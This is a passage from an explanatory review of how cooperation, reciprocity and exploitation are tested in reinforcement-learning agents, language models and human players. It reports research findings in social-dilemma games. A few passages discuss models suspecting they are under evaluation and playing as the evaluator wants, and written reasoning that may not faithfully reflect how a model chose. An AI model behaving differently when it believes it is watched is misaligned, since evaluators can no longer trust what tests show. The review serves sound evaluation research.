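Suppose the training partner always opens with C, C, D. One probe replays those moves and then cooperates. Another scrambles them into C, D, C before cooperating, so it defects just as often but in the wrong round. A third replays the correct signal and then always defects. The table shows how often different agents would cooperate in rounds 5 to 10, assuming that the handshake agents always defect after a wrong signal:

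| Agent under test | Signal, then cooperation | Scrambled signal, then cooperation | Signal, then defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Grim trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Handshake, then retaliates if provoked | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Handshake, then always cooperates | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The scrambled signal distinguishes the handshake agents from tit-for-tat, and the defector that gives the correct signal shows how the handshake agents differ from each other. TF1 retaliates if its partner defects after the handshake, so it combines a convention with reciprocity. Handshake, an older, hand-written strategy in the same study, keeps cooperating whatever its partner does afterwards, so any partner that copied its opening could exploit it for the rest of the game.

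An experimenter who doesn't know what the signal is can look for it in self-play logs. A pair that defects in the same early round of every game and then always cooperates may be using a handshake. If the logs don't reveal the signal, the experimenter can replay the training partner's whole opening and then scramble shorter and shorter parts of it until the agent's response no longer changes.

### Recognition signals in the Melting Pot contest

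Agents in a grid world can signal through their positions and actions. In the contest that Trivedi and colleagues organised, some of the tested agents formed a line in Clean Up to recognise one another. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes a scenario in which the unfamiliar players would clean the river if one of the tested agents started cleaning. The agents that had lined up prompted the unfamiliar players to clean and then switched to eating apples full-time.

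At least two of the leading teams wrote such line-ups by hand, so the contest is not evidence that training alone produces them. One team's agents gathered at the west wall, and at step 35 the two nearest the water became cleaners while the others picked apples. Another team's agents lined up within 30 steps, counted their teammates and divided the work based on that count, so that in a group of three, one cleaned and two ate.

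The agents that used the west wall had a different signal in Territory, which was to turn and fire a paint beam in a fixed sequence. They treated any neighbour that didn't do the same as a stranger. When two players met later, each fired the beam to identify itself. The agents also treated anyone they saw firing more than eight times as a stranger, because there were only eight other players to greet.

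Another team wanted its agents to cooperate with one another in the prisoner's dilemma and defect against strangers. The team couldn't find a reliable way to tell the two apart from images alone, so it trained its agents to cooperate with everyone. An agent that cooperates indiscriminately may do so only because it had no usable cue for telling partners apart.

To test the line-up, the experimenter could send a scripted stranger to stand in the line before the deadline and see whether the agents count it as a teammate. As a control, the same stranger could stand there after the deadline. A recorded route may fail if another player blocks the way, so the experimenter should check that the stranger reached its place.

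### Giving a language model its own name

Experimenters can change an identity cue for a language model by editing a few words in the prompt. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) compared games in which a model was told it was playing "another AI agent" with games in which the prompt gave the model's own name as the other player's.

They used a repeated public goods game with 20 rounds. In each round, every player gets 10 points and contributes some number of them to a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally. With two players, someone who contributes C points when the total contribution is T earns

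10 − C + 0.8T

For each point a player contributes, that player loses 0.2 points and the other player gains 0.8. Both players get 10 points if neither contributes anything and 16 if both contribute everything.

GPT-4o played Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick played Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. All four have since been superseded. Each model's prompt asked it to prioritise collective welfare, asked it to maximise its own payoff, or gave only the rules. Each pair played 100 games with each of the nine combinations of prompts in each identity condition. The names were false, because no model was playing itself.

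A second study reworded the prompts, stopped asking for reasons before each move and stopped reminding the models every round whom they were playing. The table shows how many more points per round each model contributed when the prompt used its own name, averaged over the three prompts its partner could have:

| Model | Study 1: collective | Study 1: neutral | Study 1: selfish | Study 2: collective | Study 2: neutral | Study 2: selfish |
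|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.1 | +0.9 | +2.1 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.2 | +0.4 | +3.4 | −0.9 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.7 | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | −0.3 | +3.4 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

In the first study, every model except Llama 4 contributed less under its own name with the collective prompt and more with the selfish one. The largest change for any combination of prompts was 4.2 points. Long and Teplica conclude that the differences carried over more weakly to the second study, but the increase under the selfish prompt almost disappeared. The largest change in that study was 1.3 points.

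A mistake in the prompt may have caused that increase. In the paper's appendix, the first study's selfish prompt with the model's name leaves out the instruction to be selfish, although the main text includes it. If the models received the appendix version, the experiment compared models told to be selfish with models given a neutral prompt, and the second group would be expected to contribute more. The omission can't explain why contributions fell under the collective prompt, which included its instruction.

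Both models in a game received the false name at the same time, so each could also have been reacting to changes in its partner's play. The change in Llama 4's contributions depended much more on Qwen3's prompt than on its own. Llama 4 contributed 1.6 points less when Qwen3 had the collective prompt, 0.1 less when Qwen3 had the neutral one and 2.3 more when Qwen3 had the selfish one. Qwen3's own contributions changed in the same directions. Llama 4 was also the only model without a gap of two or three points in the first round, before either player had seen a move. It may have been responding only to Qwen3's moves and not to the name, a possibility that a scripted partner would have ruled out.

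The first-round gaps are good evidence that the other three models responded to something in the prompt, but it is less clear that they recognised themselves. The prompt gave a model's name without adding "this is you", and Sonnet 4 once took its own name as a sign that it was playing another AI rather than a human. It also sometimes treated the repeated reminders as suspicious. A control with a different model's name would show whether a model's own name matters more than any other.

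A third study had four copies of the same model play together, so the name each player was given for the others was accurate. Each model played 50 games under each prompt and identity condition. With the collective prompt, naming the other players raised contributions this time, by up to nearly 2.5 points a round for Sonnet 4 and 1.5 for Llama 4. Qwen3 contributed more in the first five rounds. With the selfish prompt, naming the other players raised Qwen3's contributions by up to 2.5 points but lowered Llama 4's, because Llama 4 started defecting earlier. GPT-4o showed no significant differences.

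The models in this study cannot have been responding to a different kind of partner, but the prompts differed in more than the name. The unnamed version described a game "against" three other AIs and called them opponents, while the named version described a game "with" the other players. The friendlier wording might explain some of the extra cooperation, but it can't explain all of it, since the second study had the same difference in wording and contributions there mostly fell. To isolate the effect of the name, an experimenter should keep the rest of the prompt the same.

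### Reputation scores

A reputation is a more complicated cue than a name because it can show how the partner has treated others. An agent that cooperates with partners who have cooperated with others is reciprocating indirectly.

*Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) trained Q-learning agents that could see only their partner's last move, which the partner might have made against someone else. Agents that could choose their partners mostly learned to cooperate after seeing cooperation and to defect after seeing defection. The paper calls this strategy tit-for-tat, although in ordinary tit-for-tat an agent copies what its partner last did to it. Agents that were paired randomly learned to defect.

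Researchers call a reputation based only on a player's own actions "image scoring". Under this rule, punishing a defector can damage the punisher's reputation. Suppose Alice defects against Bob because he is a known defector. Her last move is a defection, so Carol defects against her, and Carol then looks like a defector too. More complex rules also consider the other player's standing, so that Alice can punish Bob without damaging her own reputation.

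An agent can also learn to use scores that have no built-in meaning for it. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, trained an agent in a game where a donor sees the recipient's reputation and decides how much to give. The recipient then adds a number between 0 and 1 to the donor's record, which later partners can see. The agent learns how to use these scores by modelling how its gifts and ratings will affect other players' behaviour towards it.

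In the main experiment, the agent had two partners with fixed policies. One never gave, while the other gave more when its own reputation and the recipient's were high. The agent learned to vary both its gifts and its ratings, and earned 99% of the calculated payoff for full cooperation. Agents trained with standard learning methods settled on nearly constant behaviour and earned 69% to 80%.

Players normally met more than once in this game, so an agent might benefit directly from how it had treated a partner earlier. Lin and colleagues therefore trained agents in a version where each donor met each recipient only once. The payoff fell to 79%, and the agent started giving everyone the same rating. But its gifts still depended on the recipient's reputation, so this did not require meeting the same partner again. One could not have inferred this from the payoff alone, because agents with constant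 policies had earned about as much in the ordinary version.

To see how an agent used reputation, the researchers gave its trained network 21 evenly spaced reputation scores from 0 to 1 and recorded how much it would give at each. They then calculated the standard deviation of those amounts, which is close to zero if the agent ignores the score. But an agent that gives more to partners with low scores can have the same standard deviation as one that gives more to partners with high scores, so the experimenter should also report whether giving rises or falls with the score.

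Even an effect in the right direction wouldn't show that the agent cares about good conduct. The agent learned to discriminate between partners because this raised its own payoff. When it played a prisoner's dilemma version with partners that followed a strict reputation rule, it also exploited partners in good standing to get the temptation payoff of 5.

When a score accurately reflects past conduct, an agent that uses reputation to reciprocate behaves the same as one that simply obeys the score. The experimenter can separate them by giving partners misleading scores in a repeated game. Over ten rounds, an agent that obeys the score will always cooperate with a high-scoring defector and never with a low-scoring cooperator. An agent that treats the score as provisional evidence, using it only for its opening move and then playing tit-for-tat, will cooperate with the defector in one round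 and with the cooperator in nine.

In games where partners meet only once, the agent has no chance to correct a misleading score. The experimenter can instead train new agents with the scale reversed, so that good conduct earns low scores. If the new agents learn to favour low-scoring partners, their behaviour depends on what the score predicted in training. If the experimenter assigns scores at random during training, agents that learn from the results of relying on scores should stop using them. Even with these results, a trained agent could still trust a false score later, because its policy is fixed by then.

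## Testing language-model agents, whose answers depend on the prompt

A false name or reputation score can mislead an agent about its partner. A language model's play can also change with prompt details that carry no information about the partner.

A reinforcement-learning agent receives the game in the same format in testing as in training. A language model receives a written description of the game and a list of earlier moves, and a program converts its reply into a move. Two descriptions with identical incentives can produce different play. The model's training data probably also includes text about the prisoner's dilemma, so it may recognise the game and follow what people have written about it instead of responding to its partner.

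Language models are easier to test in one respect, because the experimenter can write the history of play into the prompt. To find out what a model does after exploiting its partner, the experimenter can include such a round in that history instead of forcing the model to defect during play. But the history may then contain moves the model might never have chosen.

### The same game in different units

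Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number shouldn't change how an agent plays. For example, cooperating with a grim-trigger partner yields a higher return than defecting if γ is above (T − R)/(T − P), and the multiplier cancels out of that fraction. Han and colleagues built their experiment on this change because most other changes to a prompt might give a model some reason to play differently.

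Their prompt described a criminal interrogation with penalties to minimise. Two cooperators got a penalty of 2 each and two defectors 6 each. If only one player defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator 10. The researchers multiplied these numbers by ten different constants, from 0.01 to 1,000. Two copies of a model then played ten rounds, knowing the length in advance. With five models, five languages and 40 games for each combination, this came to 10,000 games. The table shows how often each model cooperated, averaged over the languages:

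| Model | Scale 0.01 | Scale 1 | Scale 1,000 | Lowest and highest of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7% | 45.2% | 40.1% | 37.1%, 45.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 57.6% | 65.3% | 43.8%, 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2% | 77.4% | 68.2% | 68.2%, 87.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6% | 41.6% | 41.1% | 39.9%, 49.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 80.9% | 86.5% | 27.4%, 91.0% |

Grok looks like a defector at the smallest scale and a cooperator at the normal one. GPT also cooperated more as the numbers grew, Qwen cooperated slightly less, and Gemini's and Claude's cooperation rose and fell. The largest changes came at the small scales. Averaging the models hides much of the effect because their cooperation changed in different directions. The five-model average varied by 15 percentage points, while a typical model varied by 25.

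Some variation across ten scales would arise by chance, so Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times. For four of the models, no shuffle produced a range as large as the real one, and for Claude very few did. They also repeated four of Gemini's conditions, and cooperation changed by at most 3.8 points.

The prediction of no change assumes that only the penalties matter to the model's choice. If a model also gave some fixed weight to cooperation itself, that weight would matter less as the penalties grew, and cooperation would fall. Defecting saves a player 2 or 4 penalty points at scale 1, but 2,000 or 4,000 at scale 1,000. This might explain Qwen's results, but it can't explain those of Grok or GPT, whose cooperation rose.

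Another possibility is that models handle small fractions differently because they are rarer in text. Han and colleagues' design can't settle this, though they did rule out the number of decimal places as the explanation for Gemini. Writing the penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed Gemini's cooperation by about 1 point, while raising the scale from 0.1 to 1 changed it by nearly 10.

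The effect of scale also depended on the language. Grok's cooperation in English ranged from 14% to 100%, while Qwen's in French varied by only 8 points. Comparisons of overall cooperation between languages are less reliable, because the Chinese and Arabic prompts listed penalties but mistakenly told the model to maximise its reward. A model that responded by maximising the listed numbers would always cooperate, since cooperating carries the larger penalty whatever the partner does.

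### When "cooperative" means less cooperation

Each player also got a one-line persona, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The next table shows how many percentage points more often players cooperated with the cooperative persona than with the selfish one:

| Model | Scales 0.01 and 0.1 | Scales 0.25 and above |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 |
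| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |

When no penalty in the prompt was above 1, all five models cooperated more if told to be selfish. With larger penalties, Claude and Gemini cooperated less if told to be selfish, as intended, while the persona had no clear effect on GPT. At every scale, Qwen and Grok cooperated more if told to be selfish.

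Han and colleagues think the interrogation story is the most likely reason for Qwen's and Grok's results, because a suspect can cooperate with an accomplice or with the police, and cooperating with the police means defecting in the game. This ambiguity doesn't explain why Claude and Gemini reversed only at small scales. The persona worked as intended throughout in a sixth model, which the researchers reported separately because its provider had marked it as a preview.

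With these prompts, Qwen cooperated 7% of the time as a "cooperative" player and 80% as a "selfish" one. Its cooperative persona would therefore have been a bad control for showing what high cooperation looks like.

### Responding to its own last move

In all five models, persistence (the effect of a player's own last move) was larger than reciprocity (the effect of its partner's). The gap was 0.84 for Qwen, 0.50 for Grok, 0.40 for Gemini, about 0.14 for GPT and 0.05 for Claude. Reciprocity was positive in every model except Qwen.

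These gaps may overstate how much the models respond to their own moves, because Han and colleagues calculated the contrasts for each combination of model, language and scale, which mixes players with different personas. Suppose that Qwen's players ignored the history and cooperated at random, 7% of the time with one persona and 80% with the "selfish" one. A player that had just cooperated would probably have the "selfish" persona, so players in that position would cooperate again 74% of the time, compared with 20% for those that had just defected. Persistence would then be 0.54 and reciprocity zero.

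Claude's two personas differed by about 20 points, so the same calculation gives a persistence of about 0.05, which is as large as Claude's whole gap. Calculating the contrasts separately for each persona would remove this problem.

Each model also played only itself, so changing the scale affected both players at once. A rise in cooperation after the first round could therefore come from either player responding to the other. Only the opening move can't be a response to the other player. Grok's cooperation on that move varied by 76 points across the scales, so for Grok at least, the scale itself had a large effect.

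Self-play also can't show how these models would treat a different partner. In English, Grok cooperated essentially always at scales 10 and 1,000, as any of the reciprocators or an indiscriminate cooperator would. To test whether scale changes Grok's disposition, an experimenter would have it play a scripted defector at several scales and compare its retaliation.

Three of the five models were the small, cheap versions in their families, and stronger models may be less sensitive to such details.

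### How much of the past the model sees

The experimenter also chooses how many past rounds to include in the prompt. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied this number from 0 to 80 in *The Memory Curse*. Copies of seven open-weight models played four games of up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. Cooperation fell with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game.

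Some of these falls were small, and in the prisoner's dilemma cooperation fell in only two of the seven models. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it was shown two rounds and 21% when it was shown 80. Mistral-7B went from 97% to 85%. The other five cooperated almost without exception at every length from one round up, so their records contained hardly any defections.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the length of the history or its content was responsible by keeping 80 rounds in the prompt but replacing 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. They used the Trust Game, where one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the return. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tried. This is good evidence that the content mattered, but weaker evidence of reciprocity, because the invented rounds changed the model's own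 past moves as well as its partner's. A model that merely continued its own pattern would also have cooperated more. Changing only the partner's moves would distinguish reciprocity from this kind of repetition.

Hiding the history can be used to test for indiscriminate cooperation, since a model that sees no earlier moves can't reciprocate them, but other differences between the prompts can affect the result. Gemma-3-12B cooperated in 2.7% of rounds when shown no history and in 100% when shown one round of it. There is no history to show in round 1 under either condition, yet Gemma must have cooperated in that round too to reach 100%. Something besides the missing record, such as the wording, must therefore have differed between the two conditions.

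Asking for reasoning before each move also affected cooperation. When Llama-3.3-70B could see 80 rounds, it always cooperated without written reasoning but only 7% of the time with it. This isn't typical, because it was the largest drop Liu and colleagues found and occurred in the game that was hardest for that model. Still, an experimenter who switches reasoning off to save money may be testing a different disposition from the one the model shows with reasoning on.

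Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning that looked ahead to future rounds. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma and from 35% to 100% in the Trust Game, although all the training examples came from a different game. They see this as evidence that forward-looking reasoning protects cooperation. However, 98% of the examples ended in a cooperative move, and an indiscriminate cooperator would also produce near-total cooperation. A few games against always-defect would help to distinguish forward-looking reasoning from indiscriminate cooperation.

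### Changing the rules instead of the wording

A model's response to a real change in incentives is informative too. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, and matched every model with every other. When the models played a game only once, all of them defected throughout. The researchers then added one of four mechanisms that can make cooperation pay:

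- Repetition: the same players meet again and remember earlier moves.
- Reputation: players change partners each round but can see how a new partner has behaved with others.
- Mediation: players can let a third party choose for them, under a plan that everyone knows in advance.
- Contracts: players can agree to pay one another for particular moves.

Contracts and mediation worked best. Cooperation based on repeated play deteriorated sharply when the partners varied, so a model's record with a constant partner may be weak evidence of how it treats a series of strangers.

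Models that defect in a single game aren't indiscriminate cooperators, at least with these prompts. If they cooperate when the rules make it profitable, they could be opportunists, or they could be reciprocators that defected in the single game because they expected their partner to defect. Telling the two apart requires a repeated game with a partner that always cooperates.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated populations in which the share of higher-earning models grew over time. With the mechanisms in place, this selection increased cooperation, as expected if cooperating had become the better way to earn points. The result is useful for designing markets or protocols for such agents, but it could occur even if none of them were reciprocators.

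### A human average without human rules

When language models are compared with people, a model can match the average human behaviour for the wrong reasons. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier human experiment with language models as the players. Each player had a position in a network and made one choice per round, which applied to all its neighbours.

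The researchers first ran nine models on a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each. They chose a version of Meta's Llama 4 for the main analysis because its cooperation came closest to the human data, so some of the agreement in the averages resulted from that choice. The model's cooperation also fell early and then levelled off, as people's had.

The individual copies of the model were much less like people. On the grid, people cooperated 37% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between individuals. The model averaged 29%, and its copies varied much less, with a standard deviation of 7 points.

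Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues then looked at how players responded to their neighbours' last moves. After a player cooperated, the model's probability of cooperating again differed from people's by an average of 39 percentage points. After a player defected, the average difference was 22 points, and having more cooperative neighbours changed the model's probability of cooperating in the opposite direction from people's. Replacing a fifth of the players with random players reduced the 39-point difference to 25, so the model's greater consistency can't fully explain it.

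### Recognising the game, or the test

In that experiment, the prompts called the two moves GREEN and BROWN to make the model less likely to recognise the prisoner's dilemma. In their study of a DeepSeek model's beliefs about its partner, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube called the moves "Cooperate" and "Defect" and used Axelrod's payoffs, so the model could easily have recognised the game. To find out whether recognition matters, the experimenter needs to run both the familiar and the disguised version with the same scripted partners. If the model retaliates in only one version, its apparent reciprocity depends on how the game is described.

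A good disguise changes the story and the numbers as well as the labels. For example, the prompt could give two purchasing agents that share a delivery slot the same incentives without mentioning a game. Some findings hold under this kind of change. In Akata and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4's refusal to cooperate again after one early defection largely persisted.

A model could fail to recognise the prisoner's dilemma but still conclude that it is being evaluated, and then play as it thinks the evaluator wants. Long and Teplica found that Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes treated their repeated reminders about its partner as suspicious, but this doesn't show how much such suspicion changes play. An experimenter could compare how the model plays in a realistic work task with how it plays in the same task plus a sentence saying that it is a test. It is best to wait until after the game to ask whether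 the model suspects anything, because the question might make it suspicious.

### Checks to run alongside the probes

Before comparing versions of a prompt, the experimenter should check that the model understands each one. *Nicer Than Humans* tested understanding with questions about the rules and the history of play. Such questions should be repeated for each version, because a model might read a penalty of 2 correctly but mishandle one of 0.02.

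Testers should also swap the option labels. In Han and colleagues' games, Option A was the defecting move. A model that picks Option A 70% of the time, regardless of its partner's moves, will seem to cooperate in 30% of rounds, and in 70% once the labels are swapped. Its reciprocity will be zero in both versions, which is one reason to measure responses to the partner as well as the overall cooperation rate.

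Testing every combination of labels, scales, languages and cover stories soon becomes impractical. Testers can instead pick a combination at random for each game, then check whether the model's retaliation differs noticeably between versions.

The number of versions of the prompt matters as well as the number of games. At scale 1, GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated 86% of the time in English, 55% in French, 50% in Vietnamese, 49% in Chinese and 47% in Arabic. The average is 58%, with a standard error of about 2 points if we consider only the variation between the 200 games, but about 7 points if we treat the five prompts as a sample of the ways someone might have described the game. Different wordings play much the same role as different training runs do for a reinforcement-learning agent, and running more games with the same wording can't make up for testing too few wordings.

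Finally, the experimenter should record every reply that the program couldn't read. Han and colleagues asked again up to twice and then recorded a defection. They point out that this can lower the cooperation rate but not raise it. However, it can also make the model appear to retaliate. Suppose 2% of all replies are unreadable, the limit they set for each run, and all of them come just after the partner has exploited the model. If 10% of rounds follow exploitation, a fifth of the model's responses to it will be false defections.

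The researchers had kept full records for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and could show that none of its 40,000 decisions needed a second attempt. They couldn't show this for the other models. It is safest to record unreadable replies as their own category and count them separately for each partner and each previous outcome.

### What a model's reasons add

A model's written reasoning can help explain a move that fits several dispositions. In Tirapongprasert and colleagues' games with an always-cooperate partner, the model's average probability of defecting was 0.60 over the first ten rounds and 0.98 over the last ten. A player that had defected by mistake and then followed grim trigger would also keep defecting. But over the same period, the probability the model assigned to the correct description of its partner rose from 0.65 to 1. It was defecting against a partner it had identified as never retaliating,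 which looks much more like exploitation.

A model can also write its reasons to fit a choice it has already made. Tirapongprasert and colleagues looked for signs of this by tracking the model's answers through its reasoning. Its view of its partner typically settled after 29% of the text when the partner always defected and 88% when the partner played tit-for-tat, while its choice of move settled only at the end. They also removed one sentence at a time and measured how much the model's predictions for the later text changed. The change was large for some sentences about the partner's record.

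The reasoning changed the model's choices, sometimes for the worse. With tit-for-tat, the model gave cooperation, the best move, a probability of 0.71 before reasoning and 0.35 afterwards. With always-cooperate, the probability of defecting rose from 0.27 to 0.83. These changes don't show that the reasoning was a complete or faithful account of how the model chose.

Testers cannot infer a model's disposition from its written reasoning either. Liu and colleagues found that some models mentioned defection in up to about 90% of their written reasoning and still cooperated at high rates. A reader who read those passages as signs of a grudge would have predicted the wrong moves. A model's stated reasons can also echo its instructions. In *CoopEval*, models mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs, but the prompts had given them selfish goals.

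### What internal representations add

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can also use that as evidence. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a "Jacobian lens", which uses activity in a model's intermediate layers to estimate which words the model is more likely to produce later. In one game with tit-for-tat, "exploit" appeared in these readings 605 tokens (words or parts of words) before it appeared in the text. In 71% of rounds, words connected with punishment appeared in the readings but not in the written reasoning.

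That percentage is less striking than it sounds, because the researchers recorded the 20 leading candidates at every position in a long text, which gave each word many chances to appear. It's also hard to tell what the words refer to. "Exploit" could reflect a plan to exploit the partner or a risk of being exploited by it, which suggest opposite dispositions.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues divided the model's reasoning into segments and found that words connected with punishment were most common when the partner moved at random. They appeared in 74% of segments with that partner, compared with 70% with tit-for-tat and 68% with grim trigger. A random partner doesn't punish anyone, so the frequency of these words doesn't simply track how the partner responds. It may reflect the model's uncertainty, or its mistaken guesses about who it is playing.

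Internal evidence is most useful for choosing the next experiment. If a model seems to be treating its partner's defections as punishment, the experimenter can script a partner that defects at the same rate regardless of the model's moves and see whether the model plays differently. Tirapongprasert and colleagues suggest the more direct approach of removing a concept from the model's activity and seeing whether the model still gets stuck in defection. The evidence would still be a change in its moves. Their findings come from a single 14-billion-parameter model, and outsiders can't apply the method to a commercial model whose internal activity they can't access.

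## Choosing words for the disposition found

Anyone who reports the results of such tests has to put them into words, and the handiest words come from describing people. Suppose that after its partner defects once, an agent defects for the rest of the game, and a researcher writes that it "holds a grudge". This could be a description of the recorded games. It could state a rule, meaning that the agent would do the same with partners it hasn't met. It could also attribute a motive or mental state, namely that the agent resents what its partner did. Each of these needs different evidence:

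| Claim | What "holds a grudge" would mean | Tests that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Description | In these games, it kept defecting after the partner's defection | Counting moves, with control games in which the partner never defects |
| Rule | It would do so with other partners too | Scripted strangers, re-pairing, changed identity cues, reworded prompts |
| Motive | It resents the partner | All of the above can count against a motive, but can't establish one |

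Grim trigger shows why behavioural tests can't establish a motive. A table with five entries, an opening move and four responses, can play it perfectly with every partner. Hardly anyone would say that such a table feels resentment, but no sequence of moves could distinguish it from a resentful player who follows the same rule.

Tests can still exclude some explanations. If the agent also defects against a partner that has never defected, retaliation can't account for all of its defections.

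### Sorting people by what they contribute

Experimental economists have had the same problem with people. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, had 44 students in Zurich play a public goods game in groups of four, with 20 tokens per player. The incentives were like those in Long and Teplica's game for language models. Contributing a token cost a player 0.6 tokens and gave each of the other three 0.4, so someone who cared only about money would contribute nothing.

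Each student chose a single contribution and also filled in a table stating how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. In each group, one randomly chosen member contributed according to their table, so any entry could cost real money.

Half of the students (22) were conditional cooperators, whose contributions generally rose with those of the others. Four of them matched the others exactly, but most gave somewhat less. Thirteen students (30%) were free-riders who entered zero in every row. Six (14%) gave more as the others gave more, up to about half the tokens, and then gave less. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

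Such a table would be useful to an experimenter with a trained agent, because it includes responses to situations that might never arise in play. The students also played only once, so they couldn't gain by building a reputation. Fischbacher and colleagues called a rising table "an unambiguous measure of the subject's willingness to be conditionally cooperative". They didn't settle which motive produced it, but all the motives they suggested were social, such as altruism and a dislike of unequal outcomes. Every student had correctly answered ten questions about the game, so the researchers thought the students understood it.

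Kurzban and Houser (2005), in *Experiments investigating cooperative types in humans*, found similar types by watching people play repeatedly. They classed 63% as reciprocators and most of the rest as free-riders or cooperators. The three types earned about the same, so they could not have identified a player's type from earnings.

Their earlier working paper, *Conditional Cooperation and Group Dynamics* (Houser and Kurzban, 2003), reports the same 63% and appears to describe the same experiment. In that experiment, 84 students played in groups of four that changed after every game. They all contributed at once, then took turns seeing the group's total and revising their own contribution. The game could end after any turn, and only the final contributions counted.

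For each student, Houser and Kurzban fitted a straight line relating the student's contributions to the average contribution of the others. They classed students as free-riders if the line stayed below 25 of the 50 tokens, as cooperators if it never fell below 25, and as conditional cooperators if it rose from below 25 to above it. This gave 17 free-riders (20%), 11 cooperators (13%) and 53 conditional cooperators (63%). Three students matched none of these types.

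They acknowledge that the cut-off is arbitrary, and it can produce odd results. A student whose contributions rose from 20 to 30 tokens as the others' rose from 0 to 50 would count as a conditional cooperator, while one whose contributions rose from 0 to 24 would count as a free-rider, despite responding more than twice as strongly.

Houser and Kurzban classified the students using the first seven games and then checked the labels against later games. The conditional cooperators behaved much as before. The free-riders still gave less than their groupmates, but they responded far more to what the others gave. For each extra token that the others gave on average, they gave about 0.23 tokens more in the first seven games and 0.87 more in the later games. A researcher who took "free-rider" to mean someone indifferent to what others contribute would have predicted the later games badly.

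### People who cooperate with computers

In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016), people played with computers, which gain nothing from anyone's generosity. The players fell into the same types as people who play with humans. Those who misunderstood how to maximise their income tended to cooperate more, and the usual control questions did not ensure that players understood the game.

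*The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) repeated the test with 845 people. Each filled in Fischbacher and colleagues' contribution table twice, once for human groupmates and once for computers that would contribute random amounts.

| | With humans | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free-riders | 10% | 17% |
| Average contribution, as a share of tokens | 34% | 30% |

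Only 7% of the participants cooperated conditionally with humans and contributed nothing to computers, as a concern for fairness would predict. Another 65% cooperated conditionally with both. Confusion could explain this, because a purely self-interested participant who wrongly believes that the most profitable contribution depends on what the others give might choose to give more when they do.

The form's default entries also affected the answers. Only one of 64 participants changed every box to zero for the computers when the boxes started at the maximum contribution, while 19 of 64 left every box at zero when the boxes started there.

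### Replies to the confusion argument

Wang, Li and Wang (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, let people play only after they had correctly answered questions about the incentives. The mix of player types differed significantly between human and computer partners, and people contributed more with humans. Wang, Li and Wang concluded that social preferences drive contributions to humans, and suggested that people may contribute to computers because they are following social norms.

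Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point to a different question in the same data. Burton-Chellew and his co-authors had asked whether the contribution that earns a player the most depends on what the others contribute. It doesn't. In Wang and colleagues' second study, 74% of the players got this wrong, although by their own measure of misunderstanding, at most 4% had misunderstood the game. Strømland and colleagues suggest that some players thought their contribution could influence the others within the same round. Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Reply to Strømland et al*, answered that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

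A more direct test is to tell people how to make the most money. In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, the experimenters told some players which strategies would maximise their own income and which would maximise the group's. This had no statistically significant effect on contributions, which is evidence against confusion as the main explanation, although the result can't rule out a small effect.

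A computer may also be a poor choice of non-social partner. *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma* reports that people playing the prisoner's dilemma treated a computer much as they treated a human, but defected 16% more often with a roulette wheel. If people respond to computers socially, cooperating with one doesn't prove confusion. The 2022 study considers a similar possibility, that people carry habits of cooperation learned elsewhere over to computers. But it points out that people could also carry those habits into one-off laboratory games with strangers, so those games wouldn't cleanly measure concern for others either.

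The same argument has arisen over why contributions usually fall when people play repeatedly. Fischbacher and colleagues suggested that conditional cooperators give slightly less than the others, so everyone's contributions keep falling. Another explanation is that people learn which contributions earn them more. To separate the two, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, showed 616 people information about either their groupmates' decisions or their own earnings. They concluded that learning matters more. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) had found that simple learning couldn't produce the pattern of contributions usually attributed to conditional cooperators.

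Some people may also cooperate to encourage others to do so. *Evidence for strategic cooperation in humans* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2017) reports evidence of this from an experiment that varied whether groupmates would learn of a player's decision. This motive is separate from both fairness and confusion, and it resembles that of an opportunistic trained agent.

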